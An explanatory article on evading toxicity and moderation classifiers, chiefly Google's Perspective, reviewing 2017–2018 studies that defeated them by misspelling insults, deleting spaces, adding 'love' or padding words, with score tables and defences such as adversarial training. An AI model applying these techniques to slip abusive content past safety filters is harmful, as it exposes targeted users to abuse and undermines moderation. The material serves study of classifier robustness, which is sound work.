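# How toxicity and content-moderation classifiers are evaded

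## What moderation classifiers do and what counts as evading one

A moderation classifier is a model that scores text or images for violations of content rules, such as bans on abuse, hate speech or nudity. Newspapers, social networks, gaming platforms and AI companies use these models because people post far more than paid staff can review. Evasion means changing content so that the classifier passes it while people still recognise what it says or shows. Researchers and users have been finding ways to do this since 2017, when a Google unit opened its toxicity classifier, Perspective, to outside websites.

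Classifiers are one of two main tools of automated moderation. Gorwa, Binns and Katzenbach, in *Algorithmic content moderation*, distinguish them from hash-matching, which finds copies of known material by comparing an upload's digital fingerprint with those of files on a banned list. A classifier handles material that nobody has reviewed before, so its output is an estimate and will sometimes be wrong.

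### The path of one comment

Suppose a reader writes an insulting comment on a newspaper site that runs Talk, an open-source commenting platform from the Coral Project. Talk sends the text to Perspective, which returns a score between 0 and 1. The site's staff have chosen a threshold above which Talk flags comments. Coral's *Toxic Comments*, an early help page, gives 0.8 as the default. A comment that scores below the threshold appears at once. If it scores higher, Talk warns the writer that it may be toxic and offers a chance to change it. The revised comment appears if it scores below the threshold. Otherwise, Talk holds it in a queue, where a moderator sees the score and accepts or rejects the comment.

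Perspective's score expresses likelihood, not severity. It estimates how likely a reader would be to perceive a comment as toxic, according to *The fabrics of machine moderation* (Rieder and Skop, 2021), a study of Perspective based on interviews, documentation and code. A common insult can therefore score higher than a serious threat in unusual words. Perspective's documentation, as a GitHub user quoted it, gave "You are an idiot" as a comment that might score 0.8, meaning that 8 people in 10 would find it toxic. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that in practice the scores do not correspond to any such level of agreement.

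Jigsaw, the Google unit behind Perspective, trained its main toxicity model on human judgements. Workers on the crowdsourcing site Crowdflower rated comments, some from Wikipedia's discussion pages, on a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". At least ten workers rated each comment, without seeing the surrounding conversation. The production model that Rieder and Skop describe turned each word into an embedding, a list of numbers that places words of similar meaning close together. A neural network then learned which words and combinations of words were associated with the workers' ratings. Those associated with toxic ratings raise a comment's score, so anyone who wants a lower score has to disrupt that association.

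Other sites use the same score differently. Jigsaw (2021) reported that the *New York Times* built a tool called Moderator, which orders comments for human review and approves those most likely to pass it. FACEIT, a gaming platform, used the score to issue warnings or bans, which users could appeal to a human moderator. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati and colleagues, 2025), an audit of five commercial services, describes a cascade in which staff read only the content that scores close to the threshold. It also describes the cheapest arrangement, in which a site with few resources lets software delete whatever scores too high. Besides deleting content, platforms add warning labels, block content in some countries or stop recommending it. Jigsaw advised its customers against full automation because "[m]achine learning models will always make some mistakes". OpenAI's developer guide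 *Moderation* similarly advises treating scores as signals and "not as an automatic blocking decision".

How much a low score helps the writer depends on how the platform uses the score. Where moderators read every comment, a low score may only move the comment later in the queue, and a moderator can still reject it. On Talk, a low score means readers see the comment before any staff member does. In a cascade, a score far below the threshold avoids both the automatic block and human review, so a change that lowers the score a lot helps the writer more than one that gets it just under the threshold.

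### Families of classifier

Perspective is a hosted text service, which means a customer sends text over the internet and receives scores while the model stays on the provider's servers. The other four services in the 2025 audit were OpenAI's moderation endpoint, Amazon Comprehend, Microsoft's Azure Content Moderator and Google Cloud's Natural Language service. OpenAI's endpoint returns an overall flag and a score from 0 to 1 for each of thirteen categories, including harassment, hate, self-harm and violence. AWS's *ToxicContent* lists seven labels for Amazon's toxicity detection, including insult, profanity and hate speech. The categories in Google Cloud's *Moderate text* include "toxic", "derogatory" and "violent", each with its own confidence score.

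Vendors change these products while customers are using them. Microsoft will retire Azure Content Moderator on 15 March 2027 in favour of Azure AI Content Safety. According to Microsoft's *Azure AI Content Safety Frequently Asked Questions*, the old service gave a yes-or-no classification for each type of content, while the new one grades content at several levels of severity. OpenAI plans to keep upgrading the model behind its endpoint and warns customers that rules built on its scores may need recalibration. A published evasion result therefore applies to the version tested at the time, and may not hold a year later even if the service has the same name.

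An LLM moderator is a large language model instructed or fine-tuned to judge whether content breaks a rule. Meta's Llama Guard and Google's ShieldGemma are examples whose weights anyone can download. A hosted service such as Perspective has fixed categories, whereas the operator of an LLM moderator can write the rule into the prompt. Hartmann and colleagues (2026) point out that whoever writes the prompt therefore defines the offence. Two sites running the same model may enforce different rules, so a post that evades one site's moderator may be caught by the other's.

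Image classifiers do the same job for pictures. OpenAI's current moderation model accepts both text and images, but only six of its thirteen categories cover images. In an example from OpenAI's guide, a frame from a war film scores 0.86 for violence and 0.38 for graphic violence, and the model flags it only for violence. Other image classifiers, such as the nudity filter that ships with the image generator Stable Diffusion, run on the user's own computer.

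### Perspective from launch to closure

Perspective is especially important in this history because it was free, well documented and open to outsiders. Rieder and Skop trace the project to a meeting between its developers and women targeted by the Gamergate harassment campaign. Roberts (2017), in *Check Out Alphabet's New Tool to Weed Out the 'Toxic' Abuse*, reported the launch on 23 February 2017. The first testers were the *New York Times*, the *Guardian*, the *Economist* and Wikipedia, according to Nieman Lab's *This tool from Google parent Alphabet tries to tackle toxic comments* (2017). Staff at the *Times* reviewed every comment, so the paper then allowed comments on only about a tenth of what it published. It hoped the tool would let it allow them on more.

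Jigsaw defined a toxic comment as one that is "rude, disrespectful, or unreasonable" and "likely to make you leave a discussion". This definition concerns a comment's effect on other people in the conversation and is broader than hate speech, which attacks people for characteristics such as race or religion. Jigsaw later added scores for insults, threats, profanity, attacks on identity and sexually explicit language, and expanded the service to the eighteen languages listed in its *Using Machine Learning to Reduce Toxicity Online*. By February 2021 the service was processing 500 million requests a day. Academics adopted it as heavily as publishers did. Hartmann and colleagues found 241 papers that use or study it, often as a standard measure of toxicity, and judge that it was never fit for that purpose.

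Perspective will shut down on 31 December 2026. Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period* attributes the closure to advances in AI and "less demand" for a separate product for this one task, and adds that Jigsaw's mission is moving to new challenges. Jigsaw will not help customers migrate. The closure will limit research on evasion in particular. Hartmann and colleagues have released Perspective's scores for 5.9 million snippets of text, but after December nobody outside Jigsaw will be able to alter a snippet and see how its score changes.

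### Error rates and thresholds

A classifier's false negative rate is the share of violating content that it passes, and its false positive rate is the share of acceptable content that it flags. Hartmann and colleagues call these two kinds of failure under-moderation and over-moderation.

A hypothetical site receives 1,000 comments in a day, of which 100 break its rules. The staff try two thresholds.

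| Threshold | Violating comments flagged (of 100) | Acceptable comments flagged (of 900) | False negative rate | False positive rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.8 | 60 | 18 | 40% | 2% |
| 0.6 | 80 | 90 | 20% | 10% |

Lowering the threshold catches 20 more violations but also flags 72 more acceptable comments. The moderators' queue grows from 78 comments to 170, and more than half of those 170 are acceptable. Because most comments on this site are acceptable, even a modest false positive rate means that many are wrongly flagged.

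Suppose the threshold is 0.8 and half of the 60 writers whose comments the classifier catches learn to disguise their wording. The false negative rate rises from 40 to 70 per cent, while the false positive rate stays at 2 per cent. The staff can catch some of the disguised comments by lowering the threshold, but the classifier will then also flag more comments from people who have broken no rule.

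Whether an alteration succeeds depends on the classifier's threshold and the category of content. A disguised comment that scores 0.75 gets through at Coral's default threshold of 0.8 but is caught at 0.7, a threshold common in research. OpenAI's *Omni-moderation-2024-09-26 Information for developers* (2026) reports the model's performance on text using a measure that summarises results over all thresholds and on which 1 is perfect. Scores range from 0.637 for threatening harassment to 0.950 for sexual content, so a single error rate for the classifier would hide the differences between categories.

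### What counts as evasion

Evading a classifier means lowering a comment's score while readers still understand the comment as abusive. If Talk warns a writer and the writer deletes the insult, the score falls because the abuse is gone, which is what the site wanted. If the writer instead respells the insult so that every reader still recognizes it, the harm remains but the score may fall just as far, so the score alone can't show whether a change was evasion.

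Jigsaw's own figures illustrate the difficulty of telling evasion from sincere edits. In a controlled study with the newspaper company McClatchy, 40 per cent of users changed their comment after a warning. In a separate study by the commenting platform OpenWeb, 44.7 per cent of the commenters who edited their language replaced or removed offensive words, and 7.6 per cent rewrote the comment entirely. Jigsaw presented these results as a success, and many of the edits may well have been sincere. But users can replace an offensive word with either a politer word or a disguised one, and someone would have to read the edited comments to tell which they did.

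Security researchers define evasion slightly differently. The US standards agency NIST (2025) describes evasion attacks as modifications that create an "adversarial example", an input that is close to the original, for instance by some measure of distance, but leads the model to the prediction the attacker wants. People often can't perceive these changes, but an attack on a moderation classifier can work even if readers notice an odd spelling, as long as they still understand the word. A small distance also doesn't guarantee that the meaning is preserved, since adding the word "not" changes very few characters and can reverse the meaning of a sentence. A sound experiment therefore tests whether the altered content keeps its meaning, using human readers or at least some measure of similarity in meaning. The attack success rate, which is the share of attempts that pass the classifier and meet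 the study's other conditions, depends on how strict that test is.

Every successful evasion produces a false negative, but classifiers also miss a lot of harmful text that nobody wrote to evade them. Implicit hate speech, which conveys hate through stereotypes, irony or code instead of slurs, can pass a classifier unaltered. Its author may have chosen the wording to get past a filter or may simply write that way, and which of these happened is seldom clear from the text alone. A classifier's false-negative rate on ordinary speech is therefore a separate measure from its rate on text that someone has deliberately changed.

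### Access and kinds of evidence

How hard evasion is depends partly on what the attacker can see. Anyone outside the company that runs a hosted service normally has black-box access, which means they can send inputs and see outputs but nothing else. Some outputs reveal more than others. A developer with an account sees the score and can tell whether each small edit changed it, while a commenter on Talk learns only whether a warning appeared. The difficulty also depends on how fast the attacker can send queries. At the time of the 2025 audit, Perspective accepted one query per second and OpenAI's endpoint accepted 25. One of the analyses by Hartmann and colleagues took two weeks of continuous requests to Perspective and to Microsoft's service.

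An attacker with white-box access has the model's weights and can use them to compute gradients, which show how a small change to each part of the input would move the score, instead of relying on trial and error. NIST uses the term more broadly, for full knowledge of the system including its training data, and says researchers mainly use white-box attacks to test a system against the worst case. It considers black-box attacks the most practical and calls cases in between gray-box, where an attacker might know a model's design but not its parameters. An attacker without white-box access can also build an attack on their own model and then try it on the hosted one. If it works there, the attack has transferred.

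Evidence about evasion comes from five kinds of work. In hand probing, someone types variants of a phrase into a public demonstration and notes the scores. This can establish that a weakness exists but not how common it is, because the prober picks the examples. In a controlled experiment, researchers apply the same perturbation (a change intended to alter the classifier's output) to a whole set of texts or images and compare results before and after. This yields rates and can isolate a cause, though under conditions the experimenter has chosen. In an audit, researchers send a large collection of mostly unaltered content to a commercial service (Hartmann and colleagues made about five million queries). Audits are the best guide to whom errors affect in ordinary use. In field observation, researchers record what people on real platforms do when they expect a filter. Only this method gives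 direct evidence of actual behaviour, but the observer can rarely see the platform's scores. Inspecting code and weights can reveal exactly why a filter fails, if the developer has released them or a researcher has reconstructed them.

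## Hand probing of Perspective in 2017 and 2018

Jigsaw launched Perspective with a public web page where anyone could type a phrase and see its toxicity score. Within a day people were looking for phrases it got wrong. David Auerbach, a former Google engineer, reported in *It's Easy to Slip Toxic Language Past Alphabet's Toxic-Comment Detector* (MIT Technology Review, 2017) that "Trump sucks" scored 96 per cent and "The Holocaust never happened" only 21 per cent. On the same day, 24 February, electrical engineers at the University of Washington ran a small test that later researchers repeated several times.

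### Nine altered comments

In *Deceiving Google's Perspective API Built for Detecting Toxic Comments*, Hosseini, Kannan and colleagues (2017) took nine insulting comments from the samples on Jigsaw's page, three each about climate change, Brexit and the US election. They changed only the offensive words, by hand. They doubled a letter in some words, swapped two letters in others, put a dot in the middle of others, and put spaces between all the letters of one. With only black-box access, they worked by trial and error.

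Changing "idiot" to "idiiot" lowered one comment's score from 0.84 to 0.20. Another comment's score fell from 0.86 to 0.02 when "stupid" became "st.upid". Swapping two letters to make "stuipd" lowered the score of "It's stupid and wrong" from 0.89 to 0.17, and spacing out the letters of the first word in "Screw you trump supporters" lowered its score from 0.79 to 0.17. The nine original comments scored between 0.79 and 0.91, and the altered versions scored between 0.02 and 0.20, far below the common thresholds of 0.7 and 0.8.

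The team then restored the original spellings and negated the insults. The climate comment now ended "you're not an idiot" but still scored 0.73. "It's not stupid and wrong" scored 0.83. Adding "not" lowered the nine scores by 6 to 15 percentage points, and none fell below 0.65. At Coral's default threshold of 0.8, Talk would have flagged four of the nine negated comments. These false positives don't help anyone evade the classifier, but they help to explain why the misspellings worked.

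### Reliance on single words

Perspective missed "idiiot" and flagged "not an idiot". A classifier that handled grammar well but had a limited vocabulary would make only the first mistake, and one that recognised insults in any spelling but ignored grammar would make only the second. Perspective's score depended mostly on whether a particular string of letters was present, and the surrounding words did little to raise or lower it.

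Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano (2018), in *Shielding Google's language toxicity model against adversarial attacks*, checked this more directly on one of the same comments. "If they voted for Hilary they are NOT idiots" scored 0.86. The score fell to 0.25 when they deleted "NOT idiots" and to 0.24 when they replaced those words with "clever". Most of the score therefore came from "idiots", even though the sentence denied the insult.

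Others found the same pattern in the first days. Quartz reported that the word "suck" on its own scored 0.93 and "Nothing sucks" scored 0.94. Adding "not" did change scores, but the change had little to do with meaning. Auerbach added it to "Few Muslims are a terrorist threat", which made the sentence more hostile, but its score fell from 0.79 to 0.60.

Hosseini and colleagues also noticed that most random or misspelt words received the same score, 0.34, which they counted as a kind of robustness. The same result would be expected if the model treated every word outside its vocabulary as the same unknown item. Quartz's list of early results includes a real word, "genderqueer", with that score.

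The Washington team found that a respelling that worked in one comment usually worked in others, as expected if the score depends on single words. They pointed out that an attacker could therefore build a dictionary with a tested respelling for each offensive word, which makes evasion much less work. In 2017 a commenter who could not see a site's scores could have worked out the spellings on Jigsaw's page and then used them on any site that relied on the service. The paper does not report how often a respelling carried over.

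### Limits of the test

The Washington team chose a small sample of nine comments. Jigsaw's page listed 155 sample comments, and Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano found that 24 of them scored above 0.6. All nine of the team's comments come from those 24. The nine are short English insults about politics that use words such as "idiot" and "moron", and none contains a threat or a slur.

Hosseini and colleagues say they picked the comments for variety and did not search for the most damaging change to each word, so larger drops may have been possible. But they do not report how many changes they tried and discarded. They also say Perspective was "somewhat robust" when they altered offensive words at random, so some misspellings failed. Without a count of those failures, the test shows that trivial respellings could defeat Perspective but not how often they would.

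The team did not measure how people read the altered comments. This hardly matters for the misspellings, because anyone who reads English can see that "idiiot" is still an insult. It matters more for the negated comments, because some people might still find "They are not stupid and ignorant with no class" rude. The correct score for that sentence is unknown, but 0.84 seems much too high.

### Remedies and Jigsaw's response

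Hosseini and colleagues proposed three remedies. The first was adversarial training, in which the developer adds altered comments to the training data with their correct labels. They doubted that anyone could cover every variant of every word. The second was to run a spelling corrector before scoring, which they thought might raise the false positive rate. The third was for sites to temporarily block a user after several failed attempts, since an attacker usually needs a few tries to find a spelling that works. Blocking would not stop someone who had already found one on Jigsaw's page, and it would punish people whose harmless comments the classifier kept flagging.

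Jigsaw took the criticism well. It had already warned on its launch page that "we will get a lot of things wrong", according to The Ringer's *A new tool uses artificial intelligence* (2017). After the paper appeared on 27 February, product manager CJ Adams said it was "great to see research like this" and invited the academics to collaborate. Adams called Perspective "very early-stage" in the statement printed in Engadget's *Typos are kryptonite to Alphabet's anti-trolling API*, and agreed that it would "only detect patterns that are similar to examples of toxicity it has seen". Users could submit corrections, which Jigsaw would use to improve the model. Pete Burnap, a computer scientist at Cardiff University, predicted in the BBC's *Google's troll-hunting AI fooled by typos* that Jigsaw would start training on adversarial examples.

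Jigsaw knew about the weakness before the paper came out. An earlier research version had used runs of one to five characters instead of whole words. Such a model can still partly match "idiiot" to "idiot", because they share most of their short runs of letters. Jigsaw's chief research scientist, Lucas Dixon, told Quartz the week Perspective launched that these models were "much better able to understand misspellings" but would do much worse overall. Jigsaw had accepted worse handling of misspellings because it expected whole words to work better on language in general. This trade may not have been necessary, since the academic character-based models that another team tested in 2018 were about as accurate as word-based ones.

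Hosseini and colleagues had warned that people could submit false corrections through Perspective's feedback form to teach the model to pass certain phrases, but they did not test this. The danger was probably smaller than they feared, because the models did not learn continuously from what users sent. Rieder and Skop later learned from Jigsaw's documentation that the company updated the models in separate versions instead.

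### The 2018 retest

The other team, from Aalto University in Finland and the University of Padua, tested Perspective as a small part of a larger study of hate speech classifiers, *All You Need is "Love"* (Gröndahl, Pajola and colleagues, 2018). They submitted the same nine comments with the same alterations, then tried a new combination, deleting all the spaces in each comment and adding the word "love".

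| Altered words | Original, 2017 | Altered, 2017 | Original, 2018 | Altered, 2018 | No spaces plus "love", 2018 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| idiiot | 0.84 | 0.20 | 0.95 | 0.94 | 0.35 |
| st.upid | 0.86 | 0.02 | 0.92 | 0.38 | 0.37 |
| i.diots, un.educated | 0.90 | 0.15 | 0.98 | 0.79 | 0.37 |
| idiiots, nationaalists, l.ies | 0.80 | 0.17 | 0.95 | 0.90 | 0.37 |
| st.upid, ig.norant | 0.91 | 0.11 | 0.97 | 0.53 | 0.37 |
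| stuipd | 0.89 | 0.17 | 0.88 | 0.82 | 0.35 |
| id.iots | 0.90 | 0.12 | 0.99 | 0.70 | 0.15 |
| mo.ron | 0.80 | 0.13 | 0.96 | 0.64 | 0.35 |
| S c r e w | 0.79 | 0.17 | 0.90 | 0.78 | 0.35 |

Most of the old changes had lost much of their effect. The comment with "idiiot", which had scored 0.20, now scored 0.94, almost the same as the original comment's score. The average for the nine altered comments rose from 0.14 to 0.72. Even so, a site with a threshold of 0.8 would have caught only three of them, and a site with a threshold of 0.7 only five, compared with none at either threshold in 2017.

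The improvement was uneven, with the three comments containing doubled or swapped letters scoring between 0.82 and 0.94 and the five with only dots scoring between 0.38 and 0.79. Tokenisation, which splits text into the units a model processes, may be the reason, though with nine comments this is only a guess. A misspelling such as "idiiot" stays in one piece, so the model can learn to associate it with abuse, whereas a dot may break a word into fragments with no particular meaning.

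It is also unclear how general the improvement was. By 2018 the altered words had appeared in a paper and in several news stories, and Jigsaw had asked people to send in corrections. If Jigsaw had trained Perspective on those spellings, the scores would have risen even if Perspective was no better at handling new ones. Testing new misspellings alongside the old ones would have shown whether the improvement was general.

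It is also unclear which model Gröndahl and colleagues tested, because Jigsaw changed the service while keeping the same address. In September 2017, Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano found that most of their 24 sample comments scored higher than they had in February. Another version, TOXICITY@6, came out in August 2018, the month Gröndahl and colleagues posted their paper. Unlike Hosseini and colleagues, they don't give the date of their test, so their scores could come from that version or an earlier one.

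Deleting the spaces and adding "love" brought all nine comments below 0.40, the limit under which Perspective labelled a comment "unlikely to be considered toxic". Without spaces, a comment becomes one long string that a word-based model was not trained on, and "love" adds a familiar word that seldom occurs in abuse. Eight of the nine comments scored either 0.35 or 0.37, although they contained different insults. These uniform scores suggest that the model was no longer detecting the insults, and they are close to the 0.34 that random words had received in 2017. The group's blog post, Aalto University's *How to evade hate speech filters with "love"* (2019), concluded that Perspective was still word-based, which fits Rieder and Skop's description of the production model. The team did not try the two changes separately on Perspective, so the test does not show how much "love" contributed.

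Readability is a more serious concern for this combination than for the 2017 misspellings. The first comment is eighteen words long and takes some effort to read without spaces. Gröndahl and colleagues admit a "marked negative impact" on readability but argue that readers can still recover the message. They didn't test this with readers, and someone scrolling through a comment section might not bother to decipher it. The Next Web reported the findings in *Google's AI to detect toxic comments can be easily fooled with 'love'* (2018) and mentioned that it had written to Google, but printed no reply.

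Jigsaw made less progress with negation. The toxicity scores of the negated comments that Rodriguez and Rojas–Galeano tracked during 2017 fell but stayed above 0.5. In *Not-in-Perspective*, Alexiou and Mertoguno (2026) later rescored the first of the Washington team's negated comments and got 0.80, up from the original 0.73. They do not date the test, though some of their references were last accessed in April 2022. They also inserted "not" before offensive words in 800 comments from Jigsaw's public data, and Perspective scored only about 0.3 per cent of the results below 0.5. That figure overstates the problem, because some of the comments contained other abusive words that the procedure did not negate, so their high scores were correct.

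## Controlled experiments with misspellings, missing spaces and added words

The tests on nine comments did not show how often respelling defeats a classifier or whether classifiers other than Perspective have the same weakness. Gröndahl and colleagues investigated both questions in the main part of their 2018 study. They rebuilt seven published hate speech classifiers, wrote programs to alter the hateful texts in the test data, and compared the classifiers' results before and after the changes.

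### How a model loses a word

A word-based model splits a comment at its spaces and looks up each piece in a fixed vocabulary of words that were common enough in the training data. Each word in the vocabulary has its own weight or embedding, but all other words share a single "unknown" entry, so the model receives the same input for a misspelt insult, a rare surname and a typing error.

The model receives "You are an idiot" as four known units, one of which it has learned to associate with abuse. If the writer types "idiiot", the model receives three harmless units and one unknown unit. A space inside the insult ("idi ot") produces two unknown units. Deleting all the spaces turns the comment into one word, "youareanidiot", which almost certainly never occurred in training. The score then depends only on how the model treats a single unknown unit. If unfamiliar words occurred mainly in ordinary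 training texts, the model treats that unit as a sign of ordinary text.

A character-based model, like Jigsaw's early research version, counts short runs of characters instead of looking up words. The three-letter runs in "idiot" are "idi", "dio" and "iot", and "idiiot" still contains two of them. Swapping letters removes more of the runs: "stupid" has four, and "stuipd" keeps only "stu". Deleting the spaces removes only the runs that include a space, so every run inside "idiot" remains. The model therefore still has some familiar runs to use in cases where a word-based model no longer recognizes the word.

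### Seven classifiers and six changes

The seven classifiers came from four papers. Two were character-based: a logistic regression (which adds up weighted evidence) and a small neural network. Both were trained on Wikipedia comments, about 13,600 of them personal attacks and 102,000 not. The other five were word-based and trained on tweets. One was a logistic regression that sorted tweets into hate speech, merely offensive speech and neither. The other four were neural networks that take account of word order. Three used a design called CNN+GRU with different training data, and the fourth used one called LSTM.

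The team made six automatic changes, in three families:

- Changes to words. One program swapped two letters inside each word of four letters or more. It left the first and last letters in place, because psychologists had found that these matter most to readers. Another program replaced letters with similar-looking numbers, a kind of internet slang known as leetspeak.
- Changes to word boundaries. One program split words in two at a random point, and another deleted every space.
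- Added words. The programs put 10 to 50 unrelated words after the text, taken either from the thousand most common English words or from the non-hateful part of the classifier's own training data.

None of the changes required the models' weights, though the last one requires some knowledge of the training data.

Gröndahl and colleagues measured the effect with F1, which combines recall and precision. Recall is the share of hateful texts that the classifier flags, so it equals one minus the false negative rate. Precision is the share of flagged texts that really are hateful. The formula is

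F1 = 2 × precision × recall / (precision + recall)

F1 lies closer to the smaller of precision and recall, so a classifier can't get a high F1 by flagging everything or by flagging only the most obvious cases. *Hate Speech Detection* (Pajola, 2019), a master's thesis by one of the team, reports that the word-based logistic regression had a precision of 0.45 and a recall of 0.57 on hate speech, for an F1 of 0.50. The test data contained 164 hateful tweets among 2,479, so the model caught about 93 of them and wrongly flagged about 114 others. Accuracy would hide this poor performance, because a program that never flagged anything would classify about 93 per cent of these tweets correctly, though its F1 for hate speech would be 0.

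The team altered only hateful texts, so the number of false positives stayed the same and F1 fell only when the classifier missed more hateful texts. Swapping letters lowered the logistic regression's F1 from 0.50 to 0.30, which means it caught about 49 of the 164 hateful tweets instead of 93.

### Results before and after

The table gives F1 scores on the hateful texts. Twitter A contains 1,430 hateful tweets, Twitter B contains 5,013 racist or sexist tweets, and Twitter C contains 414 hateful tweets aimed at refugees and Muslims.

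| Classifier and training data | Unaltered | Swapped letters | Numbers for letters | Spaces added | Spaces removed | Common words added | Non-hateful words added |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Logistic regression, characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.60 | 0.61 | 0.75 | 0.54 | 0.48 | 0.47 |
| Neural network, characters, Wikipedia | 0.75 | 0.55 | 0.59 | 0.75 | 0.56 | 0.50 | 0.48 |
| CNN+GRU, words, Twitter A | 0.43 | 0.31 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.00 | 0.04 | 0.01 |
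| CNN+GRU, words, Twitter B | 0.76 | 0.27 | 0.09 | 0.43 | 0.00 | 0.64 | 0.50 |
| CNN+GRU, words, Twitter C | 0.69 | 0.23 | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.00 | 0.18 | 0.14 |
| LSTM, words, Twitter B | 0.70 | 0.40 | 0.19 | 0.42 | 0.00 | 0.27 | 0.15 |
| Logistic regression, words, Twitter A | 0.50 | 0.30 | 0.04 | 0.18 | 0.01 | 0.48 | 0.45 |

Deleting the spaces lowered the scores of four of the five word-based models to 0.00 and the fifth to 0.01. The character-based models fell from 0.75 to about 0.55, probably because they lost the character sequences that include a space, which mark where words begin and end. Splitting words with extra spaces had no effect on the character-based models but lowered the word-based models' scores to between 0.04 and 0.43.

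The scores of 0.00 depend on what a model has learned about the unknown unit. The team saw this directly in the CNN+GRU model trained on Twitter C. In a separate test on tweets that were offensive but not hateful, this model correctly passed 89 per cent, while four other models passed between 23 and 40 per cent. It passed so many because, on average, more than 40 per cent of the words in each tweet were outside its vocabulary, and it had learned to associate the unknown unit with ordinary speech.

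Gröndahl and colleagues also tried the combination they had used on Perspective, missing spaces plus "love". HIIT's *Hate speech detecting AIs are fools for "love"*, a news release from a Finnish research institute, gives the example of "I hate you", which evaded detection when written as "Ihateyou love". With this combination, every word-based model scored 0.00 or 0.01, and the character-based ones scored 0.52 and 0.55. Removing spaces alone produced almost the same scores, so "love" contributed little here. The team added it in case a model treated the unknown joined text as a sign of hate.

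No human readers took part in these experiments either, so it is unknown how many altered texts were still easy to read. Tweets in these collections average 20 words, so the 10 to 50 added words were often longer than the original message. The insult at the start would still be legible, but any reader would notice something odd.

### Why harmless words can hide an insult

Added words leave every letter of the insult unchanged, so tokenisation can't explain why they work. Gröndahl and colleagues explain it by an asymmetry between hateful and ordinary speech. A post that contains a hateful sentence is hateful, however much harmless text is added to it. A classifier that chooses between two classes has no such rule built in. It weighs the evidence across the whole text, so it responds to what the paper calls the "prevalence" of hateful content when it should respond to its "presence".

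The arithmetic is easiest to follow in a classifier that adds up one weight per word. Lowd and Meek, in *Good Word Attacks on Statistical Spam Filters*, had described the weakness in 2005 for filters of this kind. In the simplest of them, the weight of a word is

weight = log [P(word | spam) / P(word | legitimate email)]

The filter gives positive weights to words that are more common in spam and negative weights to words that are more common in legitimate email. It adds the weights of the words in a message to a constant and blocks the message if the sum is above a threshold.

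Suppose a toxicity classifier works the same way. Its constant is −1.0. The word "idiot" has a weight of +3.0 and "you" has +0.2, while "are", "an" and all unknown words have 0. Three friendly words have negative weights: "thanks" −0.5, "garden" −0.4 and "love" −0.9. The classifier converts the sum s into a score between 0 and 1 with the formula 1 / (1 + e^(−s)), and the site flags scores above 0.8.

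| Text | Sum | Score | Flagged at 0.8? |
|---|---|---|---|
| you are an idiot | 2.2 | 0.90 | yes |
| you are an idiot thanks | 1.7 | 0.85 | yes |
| you are an idiot thanks garden | 1.3 | 0.79 | no |
| you are an idiot thanks garden love | 0.4 | 0.60 | no |
| you are an idiiot | −0.8 | 0.31 | no |

In the first four rows, "idiot" contributes the same +3.0, and adding two unrelated words is enough to bring the score below the threshold. In the last row, the misspelling removes the +3.0. A more abusive comment would need more unrelated words, but the writer can always add them.

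Most of the neural networks in the study had the same weakness, even though they don't simply add up weights. Character-based models were no better protected, because an insult makes up only a few of the many runs of characters in a text. Pajola describes an unaltered Wikipedia comment that called someone a paedophile. The model split it into 61 runs, scored only two as toxic, and classified the comment as non-toxic with 89 per cent confidence.

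The choice of words matters more for some classifiers than for others. Lowd and Meek tested two spam filters trained on Hotmail messages. An attacker who could not query the filters needed at most 150 well-chosen words to get half of the blocked spam through, while an attacker who could send test messages needed only 30. Random dictionary words made a message look more like spam, because spammers were already using them as padding. In the 2018 experiments, words from the non-hateful training data worked only slightly better than common English words against the character-based models, so an attacker gained little from knowing the data. They worked clearly better against the LSTM, where F1 was 0.15 with words from the training data and 0.27 with common words.

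The word-based logistic regression's score fell only from 0.50 to 0.48 when common words were added. In its training data, the main alternative to hate speech was offensive speech, and common words are not evidence of offensive speech.

Gröndahl and colleagues suggest looking only for signs of hate and ignoring everything else, perhaps by going back to keyword lists. But the surrounding words sometimes change what a hateful phrase means. Quoting a slogan in order to condemn it, for example, is not hate speech. *HateCheck* (Röttger, Vidgen and colleagues, 2020), a set of tests for hate speech classifiers, includes 173 such denouncements, and Perspective classified only 15.6 per cent of them correctly. A keyword list would flag them all and still miss misspellings. Unrelated padding leaves an insult hateful, but words that comment on the insult can change that, and a classifier has to understand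 the text to tell the two apart.

### What retraining repaired

The team also tried adversarial training, adding one altered copy of each training text. This worked well when letters were replaced with numbers, because the program respells each word in only one way and the model can learn that spelling like any other word. The F1 of the CNN+GRU model trained on Twitter B rose from 0.09 to 0.77, about the same as its score on unaltered text. Swapping letters produces more variants of each word, and the same model's F1 against that change rose from 0.27 to 0.67.

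Retraining also removed most of the effect of added words. With common words, the LSTM's score rose from 0.27 to 0.68, and that of the CNN+GRU model trained on Twitter C rose from 0.18 to 0.70. Hateful and ordinary texts now contained the same added words, so these were no longer evidence for either class. The models trained on Twitter A did less well, and the logistic regression's score fell from 0.45 to 0.30 with non-hateful words.

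Even after retraining, no word-based model scored above 0.02 on comments with the spaces removed. These models treat each such comment as a single new word, so having seen it in training helps only if someone posts exactly the same comment again. Retraining fully restored the character-based models, to scores of 0.75 and 0.76. Developers could also protect the character-based models by deleting all spaces from both the training data and incoming comments, which lowered F1 by at most 0.03.

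These repairs were tested on text altered by the same programs that had produced the extra training data, so the scores don't show how the models would handle a new kind of alteration.

Gröndahl and colleagues concluded that word-based models had no comparable remedy for missing spaces, but a program with a dictionary could put the spaces back. They say people can read a sentence without spaces because there is rarely more than one sensible way to divide it, and the program could use the same fact. Moh, Moh and Khieu (2020) argue more generally in *No "Love" Lost* that evaders are limited in what they can change because they have to preserve the meaning for readers, so defenders can reverse many of the changes without significant retraining.

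### Dependence on the training data

Four of the designs performed about equally well when the team trained them on each dataset in turn. Their F1 scores, averaged over the hateful and ordinary classes, were between 0.78 and 0.87 on three of the datasets and between 0.63 and 0.70 on Twitter A. Models trained on one dataset and tested on another never scored above 0.51. The character-based logistic regression fell from 0.86 on Wikipedia comments to between 0.24 and 0.50 on tweets.

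Vocabulary is part of the reason. Pajola found that an insult for women, common on Twitter, appeared in only eight sentences of the Wikipedia training data. The model never learned it and rated a direct insult containing it as non-toxic with 83 per cent probability. Writers can therefore evade a classifier without changing any letters if their community uses words that were rare in the classifier's training data. Differences in labelling also contribute, since one dataset marks personal attacks and another marks racism and sexism. Some apparent errors are disagreements about what counts as hate, and the experiment can't separate these from errors caused by unfamiliar words.

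### Later tests on Perspective and newer models

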